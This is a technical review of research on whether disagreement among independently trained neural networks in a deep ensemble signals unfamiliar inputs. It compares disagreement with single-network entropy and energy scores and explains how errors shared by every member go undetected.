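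Checkpoints from one run gave largely the same labels, while networks trained from different seeds disagreed much more. The weight vectors from two seeds were also almost at right angles. The disagreement in labels is better evidence that the networks learned different functions. The angle alone wouldn't prove much, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weight vector but not the function.

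Less accurate networks can disagree more often, so Fort and colleagues also divided the disagreement by the error rate. To find an upper limit, they calculated how often two networks would disagree if their errors were unrelated. With ten classes and 90% accuracy, their formula gives about 19%. In 18% of cases exactly one network is right, and in just under 1% both are wrong but choose different labels. Networks trained from different seeds stayed below this limit, so their errors are partly related.

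Ensembles of independent networks still did better than several methods that need less compute because they make variants of one trained network, for example by switching off random units (dropout) or moving the weights in random directions. At a given accuracy, these variants differed less than independent networks did. The ensembles' advantage was larger for harder problems and more powerful networks.

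In another experiment, Fort and colleagues followed a path through weight space between two independently trained solutions. The loss rises sharply in the middle of a straight path, but they constructed a curved one along which the loss stayed low and accuracy stayed fairly constant. The predicted labels still changed along the curved path. This is good evidence for the second premise as well as the third, because it shows that many networks fit the data about equally well but compute different functions.

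A seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. When Fort and colleagues varied these separately, each produced some diversity, but the starting weights mattered more. A higher learning rate increased the effect of data order. Even with the same starting weights and the same batches, two runs on a graphics processor (GPU) did not give exactly the same predictions, whereas runs on Google's TPU chips did.

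These label comparisons used CIFAR-10 images, so they also show that members disagree on familiar inputs, and the first premise seems to hold only roughly for images that the networks didn't train on. An anomaly detector needs the disagreement to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. When Fort and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 networks images of house numbers, the summed KL divergence of five independent networks from their average was 0.384, against 0.153 for five checkpoints of one run. When they corrupted the CIFAR-10 images, the gap between independent networks and variants of one network also widened. Independent training therefore makes the members more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, but these figures don't measure how well the disagreement separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

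### Two sources of randomness

In a network of finite width, the tangent kernel also varies with the seed, so two members differ both in the function they start from and in how they spread the same corrections. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) calls these differences functional noise and kernel noise, and splits the variance into a part from each, plus parts that involve both. The part due to functional noise alone approaches the wide-network formula as the layers get wider. The leading parts that involve kernel noise shrink in proportion to 1/width, but they still contributed noticeably in fairly wide networks.

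Kobayashi and colleagues trained 300 small networks on a star-shaped set of points in a plane and mapped the ensemble's variance around those points. The variance from functional noise followed the distance to the training points, while the variance from kernel noise followed the angle to them. The variance from kernel noise can therefore be low at an input that is far from the data but in the same direction, much like (10, 0) in the linear example.

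To see whether functional noise or kernel noise is better for detection, they removed each in turn from fully trained networks. They removed the functional noise by subtracting each member's starting function from its trained output. To remove the kernel noise, they gave all members the same starting weights, then replaced the shared starting function in each output with the starting function of a different untrained network. The table shows the AUROC of the variance for the unfamiliar images named in each column.

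| Ensemble | 1,000 handwritten digits; clothing | 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs; house numbers | 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs; scenes | All of CIFAR-10; house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.971 | 0.516 | 0.789 | 0.557 |
| Without functional noise | 0.937 | 0.562 | 0.691 | 0.554 |
| Without kernel noise | 0.978 | 0.509 | 0.758 | 0.455 |

Neither kind of noise is always better. Removing the functional noise helped with house numbers when the networks had 1,000 training photographs, but hurt with scenes and clothing. With 1,000 examples, the fully trained networks behaved much like their linear approximations, so the theory seems to describe them reasonably well.

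The results for house numbers are a problem for the fourth premise. The standard ensemble detected them barely better than chance after training on 1,000 photographs, and not much better after training on the full set. Without kernel noise, its AUROC on the full set was 0.455, so house numbers tended to cause slightly less disagreement than familiar photographs. Weak classifiers may be part of the reason, since the standard ensembles were only 40% accurate after training on 1,000 photographs and 63% after the full set. In a much larger network, removing the functional noise gave an AUROC of 0.899 on house numbers. Kobayashi and colleagues report that removing the noise improved detection of most kinds of unfamiliar image in that network, but they counted any difference with p < 0.2 as an improvement, including a rise from 0.830 to 0.831.

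### Disagreement as a gap to a larger model

Even if members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, the disagreement may not measure a lack of data. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) argue in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that it generally has no standard interpretation as uncertainty. They study random-feature models, which are like networks with one hidden layer whose units, or features, stay at their random starting values. Training fits only the output weights. Each member has more features than training examples, so it can fit the data exactly. Because the output weights start at zero, training finds the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. The members differ only in their random features.

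The proof first shows that averaging infinitely many such members gives exactly the prediction of one model with infinitely many features. Dern and colleagues write each feature's value at a new input as a linear combination of its values at the training inputs plus a remainder. The linear combinations together give the infinitely wide model's prediction. The remainders are uncorrelated with the values at the training inputs but may still depend on them. The main technical step shows that their contribution averages to zero under mild conditions, mainly that extreme feature values are rare.

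The rest follows from the definition of variance, which is the expected squared distance from the average. Since the average is the infinitely wide model,

variance at x = expected (member's prediction − infinitely wide model's prediction)²

Disagreement thus measures how much we would expect a member's prediction to change if that member had far more features. Dern and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which four image classifiers together made predictions much like those of one network four times as wide, on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

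If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance does have a Bayesian interpretation. It equals a constant times r²(x), the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, which is a standard Bayesian model of an unknown function. r²(x) measures how poorly the training inputs determine the function's value at x. Many earlier analyses obtained this result because they assumed Gaussian features.

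For realistic features, the factor that multiplies r²(x) can also depend on x. A hidden unit has one weight per input entry, plus a bias, so its values at enough training inputs can determine its value everywhere else, and the remainder isn't independent noise. Dern and colleagues give a counterexample with one feature and one training input. Two new inputs have the same r², but the other factor is 12.5/9 for one and 12.5/16 for the other, so the first has almost 1.8 times the variance of the second. With six training points and 200 features of a kind common in neural networks, the variance differed substantially from the Gaussian-process version across the input range.

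This seems a convincing case against calling the variance "epistemic uncertainty" without further argument, but the variance doesn't have to be epistemic uncertainty to be useful as an anomaly score. In the general formula, r²(x) still multiplies the variance, so disagreement vanishes at the training inputs. A distortion of 1.8 could reorder two inputs with similar r², but not two whose r² differs tenfold. Dern and colleagues don't derive a general limit on the distortion, so it could be larger in other cases.

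Their setting also leaves out one of the two sources of randomness. When the output weights start at zero, every member starts as the zero function, so there is no functional noise. That leaves only kernel noise, which shrinks as the number of features grows. In He and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the kernel is fixed and all the disagreement comes from the starting functions. Even infinitely wide members disagree there, so limited width can't be the cause. An ordinary deep ensemble has both kinds of noise, and the objection applies directly only to kernel noise.

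Functional noise may also explain an odd result in Dern and colleagues' tests on neural networks, which they trained to predict house prices from 12,000 examples. Once the members had more weights than examples, a large ensemble made errors similar to those of one large network, as the theory suggests. But the errors of two large ensembles were significantly more alike than those of two large single networks, which the theory doesn't predict. Dern and colleagues suspect this is because large networks are less stable to train, but they did not investigate further. Functional noise would also make single networks differ more than ensembles, because a single network keeps part of its random starting function however wide it is, while an ensemble averages most of it away.

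Jain and Bates interpret the disagreement between seeds more favourably, but their theorems assume that enough data would determine the network's weights. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the argument here, which depends on the data leaving many weights undetermined.

### Where anomalies lie

A theory of networks alone can't establish that members will disagree on anomalies, because that also depends on the anomalies. Suppose again that a pump's speed and flow always rise and fall together in the training log. A blockage that lowers the flow at a given speed breaks this pattern, so the members may disagree. A surge that raises both in the usual proportion keeps the pattern, and linear members would agree on it however large it was. A leaking seal might lower the outlet pressure while the speed and flow stay normal. If speed and flow are the only inputs, the members will all predict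 the usual pressure, and only the residual can reveal the leak.

With images, it is harder to predict which inputs the members will disagree on. Kobayashi and colleagues' standard ensembles detected clothing almost perfectly when trained on handwritten digits, but hardly detected house numbers at all when trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. To a person, house numbers look at least as different from animals and vehicles as clothing does from digits.

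A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. Members that fit the same training examples must give similar predictions on them, and different seeds do produce different functions, so a high score is a fairly good sign that an input is not a near copy of a training example, though it might still be an ordinary new input. A low score is weak evidence that an input is familiar, because the members may agree far from the data for reasons built into their design. This is a problem because a detector relies on low scores whenever it doesn't raise an alarm.

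The pump's operators can partly test this before a fault occurs. They can leave one known operating condition out of the training log, train the ensemble on the rest, and check whether disagreement is higher on the omitted condition than on new data from the others. If it isn't, the members agree in a region where they had no training data. Higher disagreement doesn't guarantee the same result for a real fault, which could move the readings in a direction the test didn't cover.

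## Whether disagreement adds anything to a single network's doubt

The entropy of a single classifier's prediction is already an anomaly score. It is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes, which may mean the input is unfamiliar. Disagreement requires several networks, so it's only worth computing if it detects unfamiliar inputs that one network's entropy would miss. The early tests of deep ensembles can't show whether it does, because they scored inputs by ensemble entropy, which is the sum of the members' average entropy and their disagreement, measured as mutual information.

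### What the early tests measured

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) compared the entropy of an ensemble's predictions on familiar and unfamiliar classes of images. They trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested on NotMNIST's letters, and did the same with SVHN's house numbers and CIFAR-10's photographs, and with ImageNet's dogs and its other classes. Entropy on the unfamiliar images grew as they added networks. A single network with dropout, averaged over many random runs, gave nearly certain predictions for some of the letters. The researchers used disagreement between networks only to choose images to inspect, and noticed that the networks agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1.

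Every member has the same expected entropy, so adding networks doesn't change the expected value of their average entropy. The growth in ensemble entropy must therefore come from mutual information, so the members evidently did disagree about the letters. But the histograms of ensemble entropy don't show whether this disagreement separated letters from digits any better than one network's entropy did.

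Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using ensembles of ten networks. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths, and measured accuracy and calibration. (A network is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right.) The ensembles were the most accurate under distortion and the best calibrated when it was strong. In a test on newsgroup posts, only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones.

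These scores were again confidence and total entropy, and entropy can be high even when the networks agree. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw class scores by a constant fit on validation data, gave a single CIFAR-10 network higher entropy on house numbers than the ensemble had. The same constant also changes the entropy on familiar images, so the higher entropy isn't evidence of better detection.

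Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether ensembles do better simply because they have more weights. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve its accuracy or calibration under medium to strong distortion. This suggested that ensembles provide a benefit a larger network can't, but later researchers have disputed that.

### Comparing images at equal member uncertainty

Disagreement is usually higher on unfamiliar images, but so is each network's own uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a control that separates the two by comparing disagreement on familiar and shifted images for which the member networks had the same average uncertainty.

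They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability. The ensemble's uncertainty then splits in the same way as entropy does:

1 − Σ_c p̄(c)² = (1/M) Σₘ [1 − Σ_c pₘ(c)²] + variance of the probabilities

To see why the control is the right one, let A be the average member uncertainty and D the disagreement. A detector that receives only these two numbers can't do better than to rank images by how much more likely the pair is on shifted images than on familiar ones. This ratio has two factors:

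p(A, D | shifted) / p(A, D | familiar) = [p(A | shifted) / p(A | familiar)] × [p(D | A, shifted) / p(D | A, familiar)]

The control compares the two distributions in the last factor. If they are the same, the factor is 1 and the best detector does not use D, even if D on its own is much higher on shifted images.

Abe and colleagues trained five networks of each of ten designs on CIFAR-10 and five of each of three designs on ImageNet. Their shifted images came from CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected by the same procedures as the original datasets, and from CINIC-10, which has CIFAR-10's classes but takes its photographs from ImageNet. They also used synthetic corruptions such as blur and noise.

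As expected, disagreement, measured by variance, was higher on shifted images overall, because the members themselves were more uncertain about those images. At equal average member uncertainty, the curves for familiar and shifted images were nearly identical. The areas under them differed by about 1% in the main examples, and in most other cases the difference was a few percent or not statistically significant. Mutual information gave the same results as variance. A few corruptions, such as the strongest noise for one network design, produced sizeable differences, but with no consistent pattern across designs.

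Abe and colleagues checked whether any method could pass this test by applying it to a Gaussian process, the Bayesian model from the previous section, with 25 training points between 0 and 5. At equal predicted noise, the model's variance was much higher for inputs between −5 and 0 than for inputs in the training range. The test can evidently detect the right kind of uncertainty, which the deep ensembles lacked.

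The result has two limits. All the shifted images belonged to classes the networks knew, so the test covers covariate shift but not new classes. Also, A is an average over the whole ensemble, and one network's uncertainty is a noisier version of it. Several networks may therefore still detect unfamiliar images better than one, even if disagreement adds nothing to A.

### Disagreement and larger networks

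Abe and colleagues also asked what disagreement measures, using the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). For any input, the members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's Brier score equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Suppose there are two classes, and two members give the right one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble averages their probabilities to 0.7 and scores 0.18. The difference, 0.08, equals the variance, so disagreement measures how much averaging the predictions improves the Brier score.

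Abe and colleagues then compared this improvement with the improvement from using a bigger network. An ensemble of four small networks and a single wide network had nearly the same accuracy, about 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and about 86% on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, the researchers calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on the Brier score of a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

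Some of this correlation is probably built in, because both improvements start from the same small network, and an image that it gets badly wrong leaves room for both to do better. But in statistical tests, the ensemble and the wide network were no less alike than two ensembles or two single networks of similar accuracy. Dern and colleagues later proved a similar relation for random-feature models.

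This seems to conflict with the finding that doubling a network's filters didn't help under distortion. The results may differ because Abe and colleagues picked a larger network that matched the ensemble's accuracy, while Ovadia and colleagues simply doubled the filters. Abe and colleagues admit that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions.

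### New classes

Xia and Bouganis ran the missing test on new classes. They trained five ResNet-50s, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, and tested them on nine collections of unfamiliar images. One contained other ImageNet classes similar in meaning to the training classes, and two more, Caltech-45 and Openimage-O, contained other everyday photographs. The rest were iNaturalist's nature photographs, textures, tissue slides of colorectal cancer, frames from colonoscopy videos, random noise, and ImageNet-O, a collection designed to fool classifiers.

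The table shows averages over the nine collections. The paper doesn't state which class is positive for FPR@95, so the figures could be misses or false alarms, but lower is better either way.

| Score | Networks needed | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 5 | 0.835 | 78.8% |
| Single-network entropy | 1 | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| Ensemble entropy | 5 | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Average member entropy | 5 | 0.881 | 57.5% |
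| Single-network energy | 1 | 0.886 | 47.7% |
| Average member energy | 5 | 0.902 | 43.4% |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, even though it uses five networks. On iNaturalist, its FPR@95 was 90%, compared with 59% for single-network entropy. On the ImageNet classes closest to the training classes, all six scores did badly, with an FPR@95 between 80% and 84%.

Energy is the best score in the table. It is calculated from a network's logits, the raw class scores v_k that the network converts into probabilities:

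energy = −log Σ_k exp(v_k)

Converting logits to probabilities discards their overall level, which energy keeps. With two classes, logits of (10, 0) and (0, −10) give the same probabilities and therefore the same entropy, but their energies are about −10 and 0. If an unfamiliar image produces low logits for every class, the energy is high even when one class gets nearly all the probability.

A single network with the energy score beat all the entropy scores of the five-network ensemble. Switching from entropy to energy lowered a single network's FPR@95 by 14 percentage points, while averaging either score over five networks lowered it by only 4 or 5. On the classes closest to the training classes, though, entropy did better than energy, with a single-network AUROC of 0.782 compared with 0.760.

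### Why high entropy leaves little room for disagreement

Xia and Bouganis say mutual information did poorly because it is high only when members make confident predictions that disagree. On many unfamiliar images, each network's prediction already had high entropy, and mutual information was low. Average member entropy worked well because it was high on those images.

One sentence in their paper contradicts this by describing average member entropy as "much lower on OOD data", but it must be a slip. Their detector flags images with high scores, and using average member entropy as the score gives an AUROC of 0.881. If entropy were generally lower on unfamiliar images, the AUROC would be below 0.5. Abe and colleagues also found higher member uncertainty on shifted images.

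The upper limits on mutual information explain only the extreme cases. With five members and 200 classes, the members' average entropy lowers the limit only when it exceeds 3.69 nats, the entropy of an even split over 40 classes. Below that point, five uncertain members could in principle disagree as much as five confident ones. If they disagree less, it is probably because they spread their probability over much the same classes.

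Xia and Bouganis also compared the mutual information of familiar and unfamiliar images with similar average member entropy, much as Abe and colleagues had done. The values were again similar, although slightly higher on textures. Adding mutual information to average member entropy helped on textures and hurt on two of the other collections. But mutual information varied much less than average member entropy, so it had little effect on ensemble entropy.

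These results come from one network design and five ensemble members. With so few members, the disagreement estimate is noisy, which affects mutual information more than an average. A larger ensemble might narrow the gap, but it would need even more compute to match a score that one network can provide.

The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. Its unfamiliar images were chosen because a trained ResNet labelled them confidently, which excludes most of the images that single-network entropy would catch. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were also more confident on these images, which left more room for them to disagree. They point to a similar effect in machine translation, where disagreement can expose models that confidently copy an unfamiliar sentence instead of translating it.

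### Ensembles as averaged detectors

Ensembles detect unfamiliar images better than single networks, even though disagreement contributes little to detection. Xia and Bouganis propose that this is because each member is itself a detector, and the members make different errors. Averaging their scores cancels some of these errors, just as averaging their class probabilities improves the labels.

To support this, they suppose that each member's score is rescaled into a probability that the image is unfamiliar. For example, suppose one member gives a truly unfamiliar image 0.8 and another gives it 0.4. Their logarithmic losses are 0.22 and 0.92, which average 0.57, while the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. Because −log is convex, the averaged probability's loss can never exceed the members' average loss.

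The argument guarantees a better logarithmic loss but not a better AUROC or FPR@95, which depend only on how the scores rank the images. The measured improvements still fit the explanation, because averaging helped entropy about as much as it helped energy, and energy doesn't measure disagreement.

In this account, averaging helps only because the members differ, but the amount they differ is not itself a useful score. Someone who has already trained five networks would therefore do better to average whichever single-network score works best across them and leave the spread out.

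### Disagreement on degraded brain scans

A medical study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three networks with different seeds to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. The networks estimate the probability of tumour at each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. The researchers degraded 271 held-out scans with noise, blur, contrast changes, or a bias field (a smooth variation in brightness across the scan), and compared the networks' disagreement with a single network's uncertainty.

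Under the strongest bias field, the overlap between a single network's outline and the correct one fell from 0.900 to 0.882, where 1 is perfect. The network's calibration error rose by about 25%, but its mean uncertainty by only about 5%. The variance between the three networks rose by 23%, and by 31% under the strongest blur. Shet and colleagues conclude that disagreement is the more sensitive sign that a scan has changed.

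The contrast is smaller than it looks because variance is a squared quantity, and the rises in standard deviation are only about 11% and 14%. Both are still above 5%, but a larger percentage rise isn't necessarily easier to detect. If disagreement varies by a factor of two among clean scans, a 31% rise would be hard to notice in a single scan. The measurements also covered only the region in and around the predicted and correct tumour outlines, and a hospital wouldn't have the correct outline for a new scan.

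The study also doesn't control for average member uncertainty. The ensemble's confidence-based uncertainty responded more than the single network's did, though less than disagreement did. So it isn't clear how much of the extra sensitivity came from disagreement and how much from using three networks.

There is still reason to expect disagreement to be more useful here than on ImageNet. The single network stayed confident as its outlines got worse, so ensemble members could still disagree, as with ImageNet-O. Averaging over a scan's many voxels also reduces the noise in a variance computed from only three networks. The advantage applies to whole scans, since the uncertainty scores became slightly worse at finding mislabeled voxels within a scan as the degradation increased.

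### Transformers and pretrained encoders

Most of these tests use networks that are small by current standards and trained from scratch. Many image classifiers now start from a large pretrained encoder, which has already learned general features from a huge collection of images. There is less evidence on whether disagreement helps with these classifiers.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* reports that disagreement also falls as networks get bigger in Vision Transformers, a design that many pretrained encoders use. Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. If each member were the average of ten independent subnetworks, for example, the variance between members would be a tenth of the variance between subnetworks. This needn't harm disagreement as an anomaly score, because a uniform reduction doesn't change how the inputs rank, but it would make disagreement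 an even smaller part of ensemble entropy. Kirsch also recovers some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into diverse submodels.

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* that large pretrained networks are often overconfident. Confident ensemble members can disagree more, so disagreement might be more useful with these networks than it was on ImageNet-200.

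One method lets an ensemble of pretrained networks share most of its weights. It splits each pretrained weight matrix into fixed directions and a strength for each direction. All the members share the directions, but each learns its own strengths, starting from random changes of about 1%. The extra members add less than 1% to the number of weights, and the results are comparable to those of separately trained networks. If disagreement takes so few extra resources, it can be worth computing even when it adds only a little to a single network's uncertainty estimate.

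Disagreement may have little to add when the encoder is good, at least if the unfamiliar images look very different from the familiar ones. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) trains a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on the fixed features of DINOv3, a recent pretrained encoder, and tests it on images of house numbers. With the highest class probability as the score, FPR@95 was 3.2%, and a new way of training the last layer reduced it to 0.8%.

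### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues object to both entropy and disagreement as OOD scores, because both measure uncertainty about an input's label, which is different from whether the input is OOD. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes, and these may not separate those classes from anything else. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, since telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs.

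Their tests scored images by confidence, entropy, energy and the highest logit. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. On striped textures, the scores did about as well as chance. For a language model that was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90% of the examples from two other collections of sentence pairs passed the same kind of threshold.

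Larger encoders are better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, but performance improves slowly with size. To test how well a network's features could separate the two, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even with the largest encoder they tested, the AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of new ImageNet classes.

They also argue directly against using disagreement. With unlimited training data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty falls to zero even on unfamiliar inputs and can't be a measure of unfamiliarity. In a test with three classes, they represented uncertainty about the last layer's weights and found that detection got worse as they added training data, approaching that of a single network.

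This test didn't use a deep ensemble, and the argument is weaker for one because it assumes that enough familiar data would determine all the weights. In the linear example from the previous section, every training input lies along one direction, so the second weight stays random however many such inputs there are, and the members still disagree in other directions. Deep networks may have similar freedom, so their disagreement needn't vanish with more familiar data. The more basic objection still applies, because an unfamiliar input may not lie in a direction where the members are free to differ.

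Li and colleagues point out that designers want classifiers to keep giving the right label when an image is noisy or comes from a different hospital. The better the designers succeed, the less the ensemble members' predictions will change on such images, and the less their disagreement will rise. Disagreement may therefore help detect degraded brain scans partly because the networks aren't robust to the degradation.

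### When disagreement adds information

Disagreement adds information when it differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that have the same average member uncertainty. For classifiers trained from scratch on ordinary photographs, it mostly doesn't add any. It helps most when the networks are all confident about an unfamiliar input but give different answers. Each member's entropy is then low, so the disagreement is the only warning in their probabilities. This probably explains the result on ImageNet-O and may explain the one on brain scans.

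Disagreement could also help when many familiar inputs are ambiguous. If every member splits its probability evenly between "cat" and "dog" for a photograph that shows both, entropy would raise a false alarm but mutual information wouldn't. Mutual information seems best suited to this case, but the benchmarks above mix ambiguous photographs with clear ones, so they don't show how large the benefit is.

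For networks that predict a quantity, the answer depends on whether they also predict a variance. A network that predicts only the pump's pressure gives no measure of its own uncertainty, so disagreement is the only one of these scores available before the pressure reading arrives. If the network also predicts a variance, the operators can apply the same control, using average predicted variance in place of average member entropy. When they test the ensemble on an omitted operating condition, as the previous section suggested, they would group the readings by average predicted variance and, within each group, compare the members' spread on that condition with their spread on familiar ones. If the spreads are the same, disagreement adds nothing to the predicted variance for detecting that change.

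## Errors that all members share

Disagreement measures how far the members' predictions are from one another, but people who rely on an anomaly score usually care how far those predictions are from the truth. If every member makes the same error, the members agree and the score stays low. Adding members doesn't help, because the new ones make the same error.

### Why a shared error leaves no trace

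Suppose the members predict a quantity. At a given input, member m's prediction is the truth plus two errors:

fₘ = truth + b + eₘ

The shared error b is the average error over all the seeds one could have used. The member's own error eₘ varies with the seed, with mean zero and variance s². If ē is the average of the members' own errors, the ensemble's average prediction is truth + b + ē. A member's distance from that average is

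fₘ − f̄ = (truth + b + eₘ) − (truth + b + ē) = eₘ − ē

Both the truth and b cancel. The expected disagreement, as a variance with division by M − 1, is therefore s² whatever b is. The error of the average prediction is b + ē, and ē has variance s²/M because the members' own errors are independent, so

expected squared error of the average = b² + s²/M

Suppose five members predict a pressure in bar at an input where b = 3 and s = 0.1, so their spread is about 0.1 bar. The expected squared error of their average is 9.002, which means the average is off by about 3 bar, thirty times the spread. Using 500 members would give a more precise estimate of the spread, but the error would still be about 3 bar. At another input, where b = 0 and s = 0.2, the typical error of the five-member average is only 0.09 bar, yet this input gets the higher anomaly score.

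The derivation doesn't show how large b is in practice. Disagreement could still rank inputs well if b and s tended to rise together, but it fails at inputs where b rises and s doesn't.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues built 80% intervals from the spread of five networks, but the intervals contained only 20% of the observations. An 80% interval of a bell curve reaches 1.28 standard deviations to each side, and a 20% interval reaches 0.25. If the errors roughly followed a bell curve, they were about five times as large as the spread, so the members' variance was only about 4% of the squared error. The rest was noise in the outcome or shared error, and the coverage figures don't show how much was due to each.

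Their ensemble of digit classifiers is a clearer case. Given letters, its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and also agreed on some J's. They disagreed more on letters that don't look like any digit. No digit is the right label for an I, so a good prediction would spread its probability over all ten. But the training images contain nothing that distinguishes a 1 from an I, so every member probably learned that a single vertical stroke is a 1, and a member trained from a new seed would learn the same. A detector that relied on disagreement would rate the I as one of the most familiar letters.

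### What the members have in common

The members of a deep ensemble share almost everything except their seeds, and each thing they share can hide a different kind of anomaly or error:

- Data and labels. If the pressure sensor read 0.5 bar too high throughout the training log, every member learns the wrong pressure. The members also share the log's gaps and its coincidences.
- Architecture. Networks of one design may continue a pattern beyond the data in the same way, as the linear models did when they all predicted 30 at (10, 0).
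- Features that discard the anomalous property. If the preprocessing averages vibration readings over each minute, a rapid shaking disappears before any member could respond to it.
- Pretraining. Members that start from one pretrained encoder inherit whatever that encoder ignores or confuses.
- Limited capacity. Networks that are too small to represent the pump's behaviour may all settle on similar approximations, which can be wrong even on familiar inputs with plenty of data.

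Methods that measure distance from the training data directly can also fail when a network discards features. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* describes this problem for a Gaussian process that uses a neural network's features. If the network maps an unfamiliar input to features close to those of training inputs, the Gaussian process does not raise its uncertainty. The same paper warns that highly correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

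Ensemble members can lose the same feature even without a common encoder. Li and colleagues found overlapping features for dogs and cats in a network whose training task did not require separating them. Networks trained on the same task from other seeds would probably lose the distinction too.

### When every member learns the same hedge

Members can also agree because each has learned the best available answer. Young constructed an example with two inputs, 0 and 1. A fair coin is tossed once, and its result, J, stays hidden. At input 0, each label is a new coin toss, independent of J. At input 1, the label matches J with probability 0.9. All the training examples come from input 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1.

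Examples from input 0 contain no information about J, however many there are, so the best prediction at input 1 is 50–50, an entropy of 0.693 nats. Anyone who knew J could predict the label with 90% confidence, an entropy of 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the epistemic uncertainty according to the usual mutual-information measure. More data from input 0 never reduces it, but k labels from input 1 reduce it to at most 0.6ᵏ nats, which is 0.006 nats for ten labels.

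An ideal ensemble would represent this doubt by having half its members give the label 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, for a mutual information of 0.368 nats. Young proved that training can remove this split. In the proof, each network trains on many datasets, each with its own J, and learns to predict the label at input 1 from the examples at input 0. Over all the datasets, that label is 1 half the time. A network that always gave it a probability of 0.9 would have an expected loss of −½ log 0.9 − ½ log 0.1 = 1.20 nats, while one that always gave it 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693. The examples don't show when to predict 0.9 and when to predict 0.1, so 0.5 is the unique best answer. Networks trained from every seed converge to it, and their disagreement goes to zero.

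Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the test ten times. The ensembles' mutual information was 0.231 nats early in training and 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training, while the true value stayed at 0.368 nats. The early figure was closer only by accident, because it came from the random starting weights.

The shared prediction of 50–50 is well calibrated, so it isn't wrong in the way that labelling an I as a 1 is, and recalibrating the networks wouldn't change it. A well-trained network also predicts 50–50 at input 0, because the labels there are fair coin tosses. Ensemble entropy is then 0.693 nats and disagreement is near zero at both inputs, so no score computed from these predictions could distinguish the input that fills the training set from the one that never occurs in it.

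The proof assumes that the networks can represent the best prediction, that there is only one, and that training reaches it. These assumptions fit networks trained across many datasets to learn from examples in their input. An ordinary deep ensemble trains once on one dataset. No example in that dataset determines the prediction at input 1, so the members' disagreement there depends on their random starting weights, as in the linear model. Young places practical ensembles between these two cases. The collapse is therefore a serious concern for ensembles of general-purpose predictors trained across many datasets, but less so for five networks trained on a single pump's log.

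### How much of the error is shared?

Language models allow a more direct estimate of the shared part. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how well ensembles predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, E, because text is partly unpredictable. The members' remaining loss splits into two parts:

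average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

The first bracket is the improvement from combining the members, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the visible part because the members' disagreement reveals it. The second is the invisible part, the error that remains in the ensemble's prediction. Squared error splits the same way. A member's expected squared error is b² + s² and the ensemble's is b² + s²/M, so the visible part is s²(1 − 1/M). As M grows, the visible part approaches s² and the invisible part approaches b².

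They combined the members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. The visible loss then equals the mean KL divergence from the combined prediction to each member, so it can serve as a disagreement score for any input, even when the next token is unknown. When the members' predictions are close, it nearly equals mutual information.

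They used web text from August 2026 to compute both parts for several families of public models and for their own small character-level models. As the number of parameters N grew, the visible loss fell as N^−γ, with γ between 0.08 and 0.20, and the invisible loss fell as N^−α, with α between 0.17 and 0.33. α was larger than γ in every family, so the visible share of the error grew with model size. A tenfold increase in parameters reduced the visible loss by 17% to 37% and the invisible loss by 32% to 53%.

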